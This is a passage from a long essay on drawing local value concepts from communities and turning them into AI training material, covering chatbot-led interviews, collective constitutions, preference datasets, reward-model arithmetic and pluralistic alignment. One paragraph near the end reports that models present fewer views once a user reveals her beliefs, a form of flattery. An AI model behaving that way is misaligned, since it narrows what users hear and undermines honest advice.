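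Claude's follow-up questions brought out answers that a questionnaire with a box for "efficiency" would have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they turned to life outside work. A Colombian office worker said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

Coding the answers reintroduced some of this loss. East Asians were the most likely to want what the study calls "financial independence", at 15%. The researchers found that these answers often connected money with obligations to family. One Korean user wanted to pay for their parents' retirement. The label "independence" suggests almost the opposite of filial duty, and because each person's hopes were given only one main category, the duty could not be recorded separately. Anyone who wants to learn values from such a study therefore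 needs the original answers as well as the totals.

The sample was large but not representative. All the participants already used Claude, so they probably liked AI more than other people in their countries did. About 38,000 of them were in North America or Western Europe and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which is 2.5% of the sample from a region with around 15% of the world's people. People who can't read or have no internet connection could not take part. The interviews covered seventy languages, which is unusually many for one study but only about 1% of the world's spoken languages.

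Claude also asked about hopes before worries, which may have encouraged people to describe AI as a mixture of good and bad. Anthropic replies that the order can't explain everything, because the tendency to mention a benefit together with the matching harm varied a lot by subject. The tendency was strongest for emotional support, where people who valued that support were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent. This is a reasonable answer about question order, but it doesn't address who took part. ThePrint, an Indian news site, notes another limitation Anthropic acknowledged, that the interviewer was Anthropic's own product. Some people may have been polite about Claude because they were talking to it.

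The biggest limitation for value learning is that the interviews asked what people wanted from AI, which may leave out most of what makes their lives good. The format could suit broader questions, but it would need stronger agreements about the data. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share de-identified answers with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices that participants make during the session. Only the participant makes these choices, so a community whose customs they describe has no say.

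### An interviewer whose manner changes with the language

Comparing groups is harder if the interviewer treats them differently. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examined the values Claude expressed in ordinary conversations that called for judgement. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the sample contained 309,815 conversations in 20 languages from May 2026. After the researchers allowed for topic, task and the users' own values, Claude was warmest in Hindi, with more humour and affirmation, and most deferential in Arabic. In English and Russian, it more often questioned assumptions and asked for evidence.

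If Claude did the same as an interviewer, it would encourage Hindi speakers and ask Russian speakers to justify themselves. The Russian speakers might then give more reasons and the Hindi speakers more stories, which a researcher could easily mistake for a difference between the two cultures. This is another case of unequal intercepts, but here the interviewer causes it.

The Indian Express' *Claude is warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in English* reports two of Anthropic's possible explanations for the difference. Some languages have much less training data, so training for consistent values may work less well in them. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. If so, some of the difference is appropriate politeness, and an interviewer that was equally blunt in every language would be worse.

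The finding needs some caution because the researchers' four scales captured only about 15% of the remaining variation between conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. Instructions to behave as a neutral interviewer might also reduce the differences. A team can check for them by randomly assigning bilingual people to an interview in one language or the other and comparing the chatbot's questions and the answers.

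The conversation may also change the values it is meant to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that even short exchanges can have this effect. Participants in the American trial said they had a better idea of what was important to them afterwards, which Klingefjord and colleagues consider a strength of the method. This may be good for the participants, but it means that a card records what someone thinks after talking to GPT-4, which could differ from what they thought before.

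### Making the interview less leading

A designer can keep the scale of a model-led interview and reduce its influence by changing the steps where the model supplies the words.

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| Opening | Ask for an account of a recent day or event, and save the answer before the chatbot replies |
| Follow-ups | Reuse the person's own words, untranslated, and ask about decisions by a family or group as well as by the person |
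| Card | Write it in the interview language and mark every word the person didn't use first |
| Approval | Include a card from someone else, and see whether the person rejects it |
| Merging | Keep cards in different languages apart until speakers of both have compared them |
| Stories | Use participants' own accounts, or write each story in both directions and show them to different people |

Marking the words would have exposed "loyalty" and "blessing" immediately. Writing stories in both directions is just as easy. If one majority thinks someone became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and another majority thinks someone became wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, the votes reflect good storytelling and the link should be removed.

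Human interviewers should also talk to a few dozen of the people the chatbot interviews, half of them before the chatbot does and half afterwards. If the woman in the farming village talks to a neighbour about her sister's house but to the chatbot about personal growth, the team should find out why before it interviews anyone else.

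## Turning elicited concepts into training material

A tested definition can affect a model only after a designer puts it into a form that developers can add to the model's instructions or use in training. The designer has five main options, and each leaves something out.

| Route | What it keeps | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The definition, with examples and exceptions | Any effect on conversations without that text | Little to set up, but space in every conversation |
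| Written principles | A rule that anyone can read and dispute | Most of the reasons and circumstances behind it | A consultation and a training run |
| Example answers | Tone, and what a whole answer looks like | Which part of the answer makes it good | Skilled writers in each language |
| Comparisons | Which answer people chose | The concept behind the choice | Thousands of paid judgements |
| Scoring guide | Separate criteria, including mistakes to avoid | Whatever nobody thought to list | Speakers' time, and a grader who can apply it |

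A constructed example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a designer wants an assistant to understand *xìngfú*, the Chinese word that Ye links to being loved and cared for. She starts with a short explication:

> someone thinks like this for some time: "some people feel something very good towards me; I know this because these people do good things for me; it is good for me to live like this"; because of this, this someone feels something very good

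This explication is an invented illustration, not Ye's own, and no Chinese speaker has tested it. The principle, answers and scoring guide that the designer derives from it are also invented.

### Text in the prompt

The quickest method is to add the explication to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The prompt has room for some sentences from speakers and a note on exceptions, so the designer can keep most of the meaning. If speakers spot a mistake, she can correct it the same day.

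A prompt that only names a country gives the model much less information. The model then has to fill in the rest from whatever its training data contained about that country, as in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

A developer with hundreds of local concepts can't fit them all into every prompt. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) instead trains a model to apply cultural norms without being shown them. The model first receives survey questions, the answers and some relevant norms, and writes out reasoning that uses the norms. It is then trained on that reasoning with the norms left out of the instructions. The paper tests the result only on the World Values Survey, so it isn't clear whether the model would also apply the norms in an ordinary conversation.

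### Written principles

In Constitutional AI, developers usually write the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, instead used principles from the public to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose). They believe they were the first to do this.

The researchers invited 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They supplied 21 examples of suitable rules because pilot participants had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. People submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity. The researchers kept the statements that both main opinion groups tended to support, merged similar ones and reworded each as an instruction.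 For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's. About half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Raters found the models similarly helpful but judged Anthropic's slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

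Another result suggests that this method may not give a model a population's values. The public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. Americans had told the researchers how they wanted an assistant to behave, and an assistant that behaves that way may resemble them less.

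The experiment also did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such a model follows any particular principle. It also describes earlier research which found that a few general principles can make an assistant fairly harmless. Specific principles are better at steering the details of its behaviour, and a principle about *xìngfú* would have to be specific.

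Lawyers have also taken an interest in the method, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its collective version as a kind of majority rule.

People who vote on one-line statements have little room to explain their reasons. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) drew out more reasons in *STELA* by having people discuss particular chatbot answers. Between December 2022 and March 2023, these Google DeepMind researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, who took part as women or as African American, Latino or Southeast Asian participants. Beforehand, the researchers had one chatbot provoke another into giving questionable answers on subjects relevant to each group, and chose borderline cases. Participants rated these for appropriateness and then discussed them for 90 minutes.

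In one case, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot answered that five years of work meant the engineer was "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that such an answer might discourage somebody from pursuing higher education. Two researchers turned comments like these into rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said.

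The result was 38 rules. About 21% of the entries in the researchers' classification concerned impartiality, compared with 0% to 4% for developers' rules for three chatbots. Only 11% concerned harmlessness, compared with 31% to 73% for the developers' rules. The gap in harmlessness may be partly because the researchers spared participants the most toxic answers, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against such answers.

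Participants received $150 each, or $6,600 in total, which is cheap for rules that come with people's reasons. But they didn't write the rules themselves, and Bergman and colleagues didn't train a model on the rules. Bergman and colleagues say it is not yet known whether community rules prevent harm better than developers' rules do.

*CALMA* (2025) has since proposed a process for deriving the dimensions of value from a group, and notes that STELA relied on themes and samples that researchers had prepared. The criticism is fair, although Bergman and colleagues did ask the first group from each community what was missing and used the answers to prepare for the second.

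For *xìngfú*, the designer could write a principle in the format that Huang and colleagues used:

> When someone asks about their *xìngfú*, choose the response that pays most attention to whether people close to them show by their actions that they care.

This drops the explication's lines about how the person feels and for how long. It could also lead a model to recommend family contact to everyone, so she adds "without assuming that more contact with family would be good for them". She leaves out what children owe their parents because that is a norm, and a person can use the word *xìngfú* without endorsing it.

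### Example answers and survey answers

Developers can also train a model to imitate good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. For *xìngfú*, Chinese speakers would write full replies to real questions. These replies capture what is hard to put into a rule, such as how to mention a widow's children without embarrassing her. But they don't indicate which of their features matter. If every example mentions a shared meal, the model may learn to recommend meals.

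Good examples take a long time to write, so researchers have often trained models on survey answers instead. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), researchers split 21 survey questions into training and test sets. They gave the models a description of each respondent and trained them to return that person's answer as a single number. The training data came from 12 countries and contained 100,000 respondent-question pairs, or 50,000 for one of the methods. The study reports that this training erases variation between cultures, as does the ordinary training that turns a model into an assistant.

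*Aligned but Flattened* reports a similar trade-off from fine-tuning models on the World Values Survey. The models became better aligned with the cultures surveyed but gave less diverse answers, which risks marginalising people who don't share the most common view.

A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that 60% of people in a country agree with a statement, and that a model earns a reward each time its answer matches that of a respondent chosen at random. If it agrees 60% of the time, it will match

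0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of respondents. If it always agrees, it will match 60%. Unless the model has other information about who disagrees, the reward favours ignoring the 40% altogether. Not every form of training uses a reward like this, so the calculation doesn't explain all the flattening that researchers have found.

Training on surveys can also have the side effect of changing how accurately models answer factual questions. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), the size of the change depended on the language and the data.

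Even a perfect match with survey answers would be of little use for *xìngfú*, because learning to choose 7 out of 10 for a woman in Chengdu doesn't teach a model what to write to her when she is lonely.

### What a comparison records

In the constructed example, a widow writes, "My health is good and I have enough money, so why don't I have *xìngfú*?" The designer prepares two answers for people to compare:

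- Answer A: "Who looks after you these days, and whom do you look after? You could ask one of your children to come and cook with you on Sunday."
- Answer B: "What have you always wanted to do, now that your time is your own? You could try the free painting group in the park on Sunday."

Both answers ask a question, suggest one activity, and are about the same length, so people are more likely to choose between them based on what they recommend.

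The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. If 80% of judges choose A, the difference between the scores should approach ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data as well as 101.39 and 100.

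Nothing in the formula represents *why* people chose A. Several different rules could produce the same difference, and they would lead to different advice for another user, such as a woman whose son takes her pension:

| What the reward model has learned to favour | r(A) − r(B) | Advice it would favour for this woman |
|---|---|---|
| Being cared for by others | 1.39 | Spend time with people who treat her well |
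| Contact with one's children | 1.39 | See more of her son |
| Staying at home | 1.39 | Go out less |

The judges may all have had the first rule in mind, but the data fit the other two just as well. The comparison records their verdict but not the concept they used to reach it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences can serve as data but not as the target of alignment.

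More comparisons help if the designer chooses them well. Here, she could add a pair in which both answers mention children but only one describes a kind child. But she has to think of the rival explanation before she can rule it out, and she would find it in the explication and interviews.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to keep more information about the person behind each judgement. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described their values in their own words and then talked to 21 language models. For some conversations, the researchers asked them to raise something that mattered to them or that people in their community disagreed about. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which shows how strongly they felt as well as which answer they preferred. The data set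 contains 68,371 of these ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £16,000 in total.

The models' ranking depended on whom the researchers asked. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. Longer answers and those that ended with a question also scored higher, so the designer's two answers should match on features like these. However, such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

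Before the conversations, people had also said how important they found qualities such as creativity or factual accuracy. These statements correlated only weakly with how they later rated the same qualities in an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences between conversations or models, or the design of the task, might explain the weak correlation. A designer who has only one of these records shouldn't assume it can replace the other.

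PRISM is limited as a source of local concepts because everyone took part in English. The researchers also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little space to discuss a good life.

A comparison also fails when neither answer contains what the person wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) likens this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests, each with four answers, three of them prepared to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which covered only 41% of people's preferences.

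Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request. Only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included at least one that expressed traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

Varying the candidate answers had a large effect on training. A model acted as judge and chose answers to PRISM's prompts according to one kind of value at a time. Models fine-tuned on the usual candidates beat their original versions about half the time, roughly what chance would give. Those fine-tuned on the varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge was itself a model, so the experiment shows how much models can learn from varied candidates but doesn't show that they learned any community's values.

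The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, far more than for PRISM.

The judges' explanations are probably the most valuable part for work on local concepts. If judges write that the widow needs to know someone is looking after her, the designer can rule out that they simply wanted her to stay at home. Asking a model for varied answers is less helpful, because a model that equates *xìngfú* with happiness could write four very different answers about happiness. At least one candidate answer should therefore come from a speaker of the language.

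### Scoring guides

A scoring guide lists what a good answer should do and gives points for each item. Human annotators can use it to make their judgements more consistent, or a model can apply it and produce the reward for training. For the widow's question, the guide might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Considers whether people close to her care about her | 0 to 3 |
| Looks at what those people do as well as what they say | 0 to 2 |
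| Treats *xìngfú* as pleasure, success or freedom of choice | −3 |
| Ignores what she has said about her family | −3 |
| Lectures her about what children owe their parents | −2 |

Answer A would probably earn 5 points and answer B would lose 3. Advice to see more of the son who takes his mother's pension would also lose 3, so the guide distinguishes between two explanations that the original comparison could not tell apart.

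Community members can help write such guides. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a project on health chatbots. It uses data collected in communities and the views of medical and other specialists to decide both the categories and the judgements. Samiksha is meant for evaluation, but developers could use the same process to prepare training material.

Even with a guide, the grader must be competent. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with human labels on 86% of comparisons between secular and traditional values and 78% of those between self-expression and survival values. These categories are very broad, and a model may well do worse at telling an answer about *xìngfú* from a warm answer about happiness. Speakers of the language should therefore score some of the answers themselves before anyone trains on the model's scores.

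### The objection to optimising values

Schmer-Galunder argues that values exist in what people do together, and that fixing them as data changes them. She thinks much of this work therefore starts from a mistake, because developers assume that they can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers, and that a precisely defined value makes a good target for optimisation. Putting a community's ancestral land and a close friend on a common scale, for instance, misrepresents both, because they are not different amounts of one thing. Timing can matter too. Repaying a gift at once turns it into a purchase, because the delay is part of what makes it a gift.

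Optimisation adds a further problem. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Schmer-Galunder compares this to forestry in 18th-century Germany, where foresters planted trees in neat rows and cleared away everything else to produce more timber. Yields rose at first, but over several generations the soil deteriorated and the forests began to die. She adds that more of a value isn't always better, since courage, for example, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible.

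Her objection applies to *xìngfú*. Suppose the reward model learns that answers about children score well, and training then pushes the assistant to suggest a phone call at every opportunity. The widow's son uses the same assistant, which reminds him to ring her every Sunday. Measured by phone calls, she is better cared for than before. But if she learns why he calls, she may no longer take the calls as evidence that he thinks of her, and in Ye's account, believing that he does is central to *xìngfú*.

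Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object that developers collect facts and survey answers about a culture and leave the model to work out what cultural alignment means. They believe that only a particular exchange, not a model in general, can be culturally aligned, because the user decides whether an answer makes sense in her culture.

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, also treat values as something that emerges when people use a model. They asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep diaries of answers that didn't fit the situation, and then held workshops on what users could do about them. Participants wanted to interpret and adjust the model's behaviour, and sometimes not to use the model at all. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own academic networks, but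 the diaries are a good way to find problems that nobody anticipated before training.

The usual reply is that a system in use acts on some account of values anyway. If nobody has given the assistant an account of *xìngfú*, it will still answer the widow's question, relying on whatever it absorbed from its training data, which would not be neutral. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models in general, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way without being prompted to.

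Orlowski and colleagues accept part of this. They say developers can make progress if they choose a limited cultural context, build a model that can express its nuances, and have it respond to the cues in each user's message. They compare the result to a flat map of the globe, which always distorts something.

The reply convincingly shows that developers can't protect a culture's values by leaving them out of training, but it doesn't justify optimising hard for whatever account of those values they have. A designer who knows her explication is incomplete can keep it in the prompt, where speakers can change it, and train briefly on comparisons or scores. She should stop when speakers no longer find the answers better, even if the reward model's scores are still rising.

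The reply also doesn't show that the system should answer such questions at all. A community might want an assistant to help with tax forms but stay out of family life, and developers can respect that by having it decline family questions or refer people to someone they trust. This won't always be possible, because some members may want its advice on family life, and a question about money can easily become one about family.

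Schmer-Galunder's strongest claim, that optimisation actively undermines relationships and other things people value, goes further than her evidence. She supports it with philosophy and analogies such as the forest, but doesn't compare a community before and after people started using an assistant. The harm is still plausible enough for developers to look for, for instance by asking speakers every year what they mean by *xìngfú* and whether a Sunday phone call still counts.

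## Handling disagreement between and within cultures

People who agree on what *xìngfú* means can still disagree about what an assistant should tell a lonely widow. Some might want it to suggest that she move in with her son, others that she make friends her own age. Developers have to decide how to handle such disagreement, and Tzeng and Dignum argue that choosing how to combine people's values is a moral and political problem as well as a technical one.

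### What pooling does

Suppose that 1,000 people compare two answers, A and B. In a group of 900, 80% prefer A. In a group of 100, only 10% do. If developers pool the judgements, the share who prefer A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

Under the standard reward-model formula, a single model trained on these judgements will score A above B by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. An assistant trained to earn high scores will therefore learn to give everyone A, even though the smaller group's own judgements favour B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Collecting more judgements in the same proportions won't help, because the share favouring A will still be 73%.

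Of the 270 people who lose out because they prefer B, 180 belong to the larger group and only 90 to the smaller one. Even if developers gave each group the answer most of its members prefer, 190 people would still get the answer they liked less.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward model learns this size-weighted average. They also trained a model to write film reviews, using judgements from a majority who preferred a positive tone and a minority who preferred brevity. The model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

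With more than two answers, pooling people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the others on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but a poorer student may never find out how to pay for college. The comparisons record how many people prefer an answer but not how much each person has at stake. People can also gain influence under this rule by misreporting their preferences, for instance by marking down an answer they like because it is the main rival to their favourite.

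### Alternatives to one pooled answer

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three forms. A steerable model can be directed to reflect a particular perspective, an Overton model presents the range of reasonable answers, and a distributional model gives each answer about as often as a given population does. Developers can also look for principles that different groups support.

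| Approach | What it does with A and B | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models or settings (steerable) | Gives A to one group and B to the other | Stable groups, and knowledge of who belongs to each |
| Several reasonable views in one answer (Overton) | Presents both to everyone | A list of the views people hold, and a decision about which are reasonable |
| Answers matched to the population's spread of opinion (distributional) | Gives A 73% of the time | A representative sample for each kind of question |
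| Principles with support across groups | Uses neither, unless both groups accept it | Enough common ground to guide an actual answer |

Training a separate model for each group can preserve differences between groups but not within them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related subjects, then trained models on different groups' ratings. The models differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. But agreement within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on ratings from women or conservatives would therefore still average over a lot of disagreement within that group.

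Ali and colleagues also found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote for each answer. This supports keeping disagreement in the data, though not conclusively. People gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 answers, so training on majority votes presumably gave the model far fewer examples to learn from.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a reward model for each group and then training the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In a simplified version of the example above, the assistant would give A half the time. The share of people who get their preferred answer would rise from 10% to 50% in the smaller group but fall from 80% to 50% in the larger one, and the total would drop from 730 people to 500. This may be worth it if the wrong answer would seriously harm the smaller group, but not if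 the dispute is about tone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports that the method performs poorly when the worst-served group is a minority. The paper's alternative, which also learns what the groups' judgements have in common, improved win rates by up to 20%.

All such methods require data on who belongs to which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that people's preferences may not fall into stable groups, and that membership can be ambiguous or confidential.

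Answers that present several views avoid this difficulty, but current models leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans for their opinions on some of 60 questions and had them rate how well eight models' answers represented those opinions. The researchers grouped participants by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and counted a view as covered if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered 35% to 41% of views on average, and only 69% of views were covered by any of the eight models.

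In an earlier study of seven models, those that covered more views also tended to seem more politically slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). This is weak evidence with so few models, but it suggests that training for apparent neutrality could produce bland answers that omit minority views. Newer models may do better, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several views by itself.

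Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* counts a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. This test could admit a widespread prejudice and exclude a tiny minority's way of life. There is also little evidence from outside the United States. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found none meeting its criteria that tested answers of this kind by country or subgroup.

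Matching a population's spread of opinion suits a model that simulates survey respondents. It is an odd way to give advice, since the answer a person gets would depend partly on chance. A good overall match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose answer A. A model that swaps these figures would still correctly predict 50% overall, but its prediction for each group would be off by 60 percentage points.

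*Modular Pluralism* (2024) can pursue any of the three forms by combining a main model with smaller models trained for different communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that matching a population this way assumes each small model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The interviews and definitions from earlier steps would help, because members of a community could at least check its model's outputs.

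Principles chosen for support across groups, like those in the public constitution that Huang and colleagues tested, are easier to inspect. Such support is harder to find across cultures, and a language model is a doubtful substitute for the people concerned. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), models negotiate guidelines on behalf of cultural regions. In an exchange about parents' control over their children's upbringing, the English-speaking side began with 75% of its weight on respecting personal autonomy, and the African-Islamic side with 73% on respecting family decisions. In the next round, these weights fell to 67% and 23%, so the African-Islamic side had given up far more. Nothing in the exchange shows that people from those regions would have made the same concessions.

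### Guessing a person's values

A system with settings for different cultures has to choose a setting for each user. It could guess from her nationality, her language or a short profile, but she may not share the values typical of her group.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent and other details of 1,000 people, and had the models predict each person's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions. The profiles made five of the models more accurate. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, its predictions were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than their own answers were. The answers of another person from the same group were closer only about 50% of the time.

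Anyone who knows only a stranger's age, job and continent will usually guess best by staying near the average, so Zhong and colleagues are slightly harsh in calling this stereotyping when models do it. The harm comes when an assistant treats that guess as the person's own view. In an example from *DVMap* (2026), a model wrongly inferred from a woman's high level of education and lack of religion that she rejected her family's expectations.

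When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations, mostly simulated, GPT-5.1's answers shifted towards the group's typical answers for only 32% of people. The researchers take this as a reason to rely on what users say instead of demographic labels. However, accuracy also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, slightly worse than with no information about the person. The answers had become less typical of the group without becoming more like the individual's. This may be because the conversations were about careers and investments, while the survey covered many other topics.

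Nationality is a weak guide too, given how widely people's choices varied within each country that Zhang and colleagues surveyed.

The language a user writes in can change a model's advice in ways the user may not expect. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three models on ten dilemmas, including one about an arranged marriage, and told them which country the user came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was slightly less individualist in the local language than in English, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice was more individualist by the same amount, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. These effects are small, and other models scored the advice.

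Jeripity Venkata also reports that all three models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than survey data suggest, and attributes this to outdated stereotypes. However, the comparison looks unreliable because the paper treats questions 71 and 75 of the World Values Survey as measures of attitudes to authority and gender. In the questionnaire, they are about confidence in the government and in universities.

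Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that models can often infer a user's background and recall the local units of measurement, yet fail to use them. An assistant can harmlessly guess between miles and kilometres, because the user will notice a mistake and correct it. But a user is less likely to notice that an assistant has assumed she should obey her parents.

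The argument for letting users say what they value is that they know more about it than can be inferred from their nationality, and that they can change their minds. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that when someone holds minority views on several matters, a model trained on pooled preferences suits her on none of them.

One objection is that assistants flatter people. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models present fewer views once a user reveals what she believes, so a woman who says she values family harmony may stop hearing any other side. Someone else, such as a father who sets up the family's shared phone, may also choose for her. The assistant would reduce both problems by asking her about her values when a question depends on them and applying her answer only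 to that conversation. On serious matters, it can still mention what people who disagree with her would say.

### Whether a community's values have authority

Suppose a young woman in the farming village has won a place at a nursing college in the city, but her parents want her to stay and care for her grandmother. Villagers value peace in the household, and nearly everyone, including her, would say a good daughter protects it. She wants to go, and asks an AI assistant what to do. Interviews and consensus analysis can show that the village holds this ideal, but not whether she ought to follow it.

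Relativists hold that a value gets its authority from the culture it belongs to. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits took this position in the *Statement on Human Rights* that he largely wrote for the American Anthropological Association in 1947. On a simple version of this view, the assistant should help her keep the peace. Relativism is a useful check on outsiders who are sure they know better, as Turnbull was when he recommended relocating the Ik. But it gives no clear answer if her aunts and friends privately think she should go, since it doesn't determine whose opinion counts as the culture's. Even if values depend on culture, it doesn't follow that outsiders must defer to them, because a duty to defer would itself be a universal rule. In 1999 the Association adopted a declaration supporting human rights.

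Universalists hold that some things matter for everyone, whatever their community thinks. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten capabilities that every person should have, including health, close relationships and the ability to plan one's own life. On Nussbaum's view, the assistant should make sure the woman knows how she could take up the place and pay for it. If she then decides to stay, she has still had the choice that Nussbaum asks for.

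Critics object that a philosopher from Chicago wrote the list. Nussbaum replies that she developed it through discussions in several cultures and that it remains open to revision. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that measures based on capabilities have gained some support across cultures, though this doesn't show that anyone in the village accepts them. The list doesn't settle the case, because it also covers the grandmother's health.

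Proceduralists look for fair ways to reach decisions among people who disagree about what is good. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free discussion, and John Rawls sought political principles that people with different beliefs could each endorse for their own reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends a similar approach, contractualism, over adding up preferences. For example, parents and a daughter who disagree might both accept an assistant that answers questions honestly, takes no side and helps either of them explain their position to the other.

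This is an attractive rule for an assistant that serves the whole village. But the woman depends on her parents for food and a home, so in a real discussion she might accept almost anything. Philosophers can imagine a discussion between equals instead, but the procedure then relies on equality as a universal value, and some villagers would deny that a daughter is her father's equal in such matters.

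### When people want only what they can get

Now suppose she tells the assistant she never really wanted to be a nurse. This may be true, or she may have stopped wanting what she thinks she can't have. Philosophers call the second case an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compares it to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguishes this process, which happens without the person's awareness, from deliberately learning to be content with less.

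The economist Amartya Sen worries that people in lasting hardship learn to want little because disappointment is too painful. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he describes a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in India. An AI assistant that relied on these answers would have concluded that the widows needed no help.

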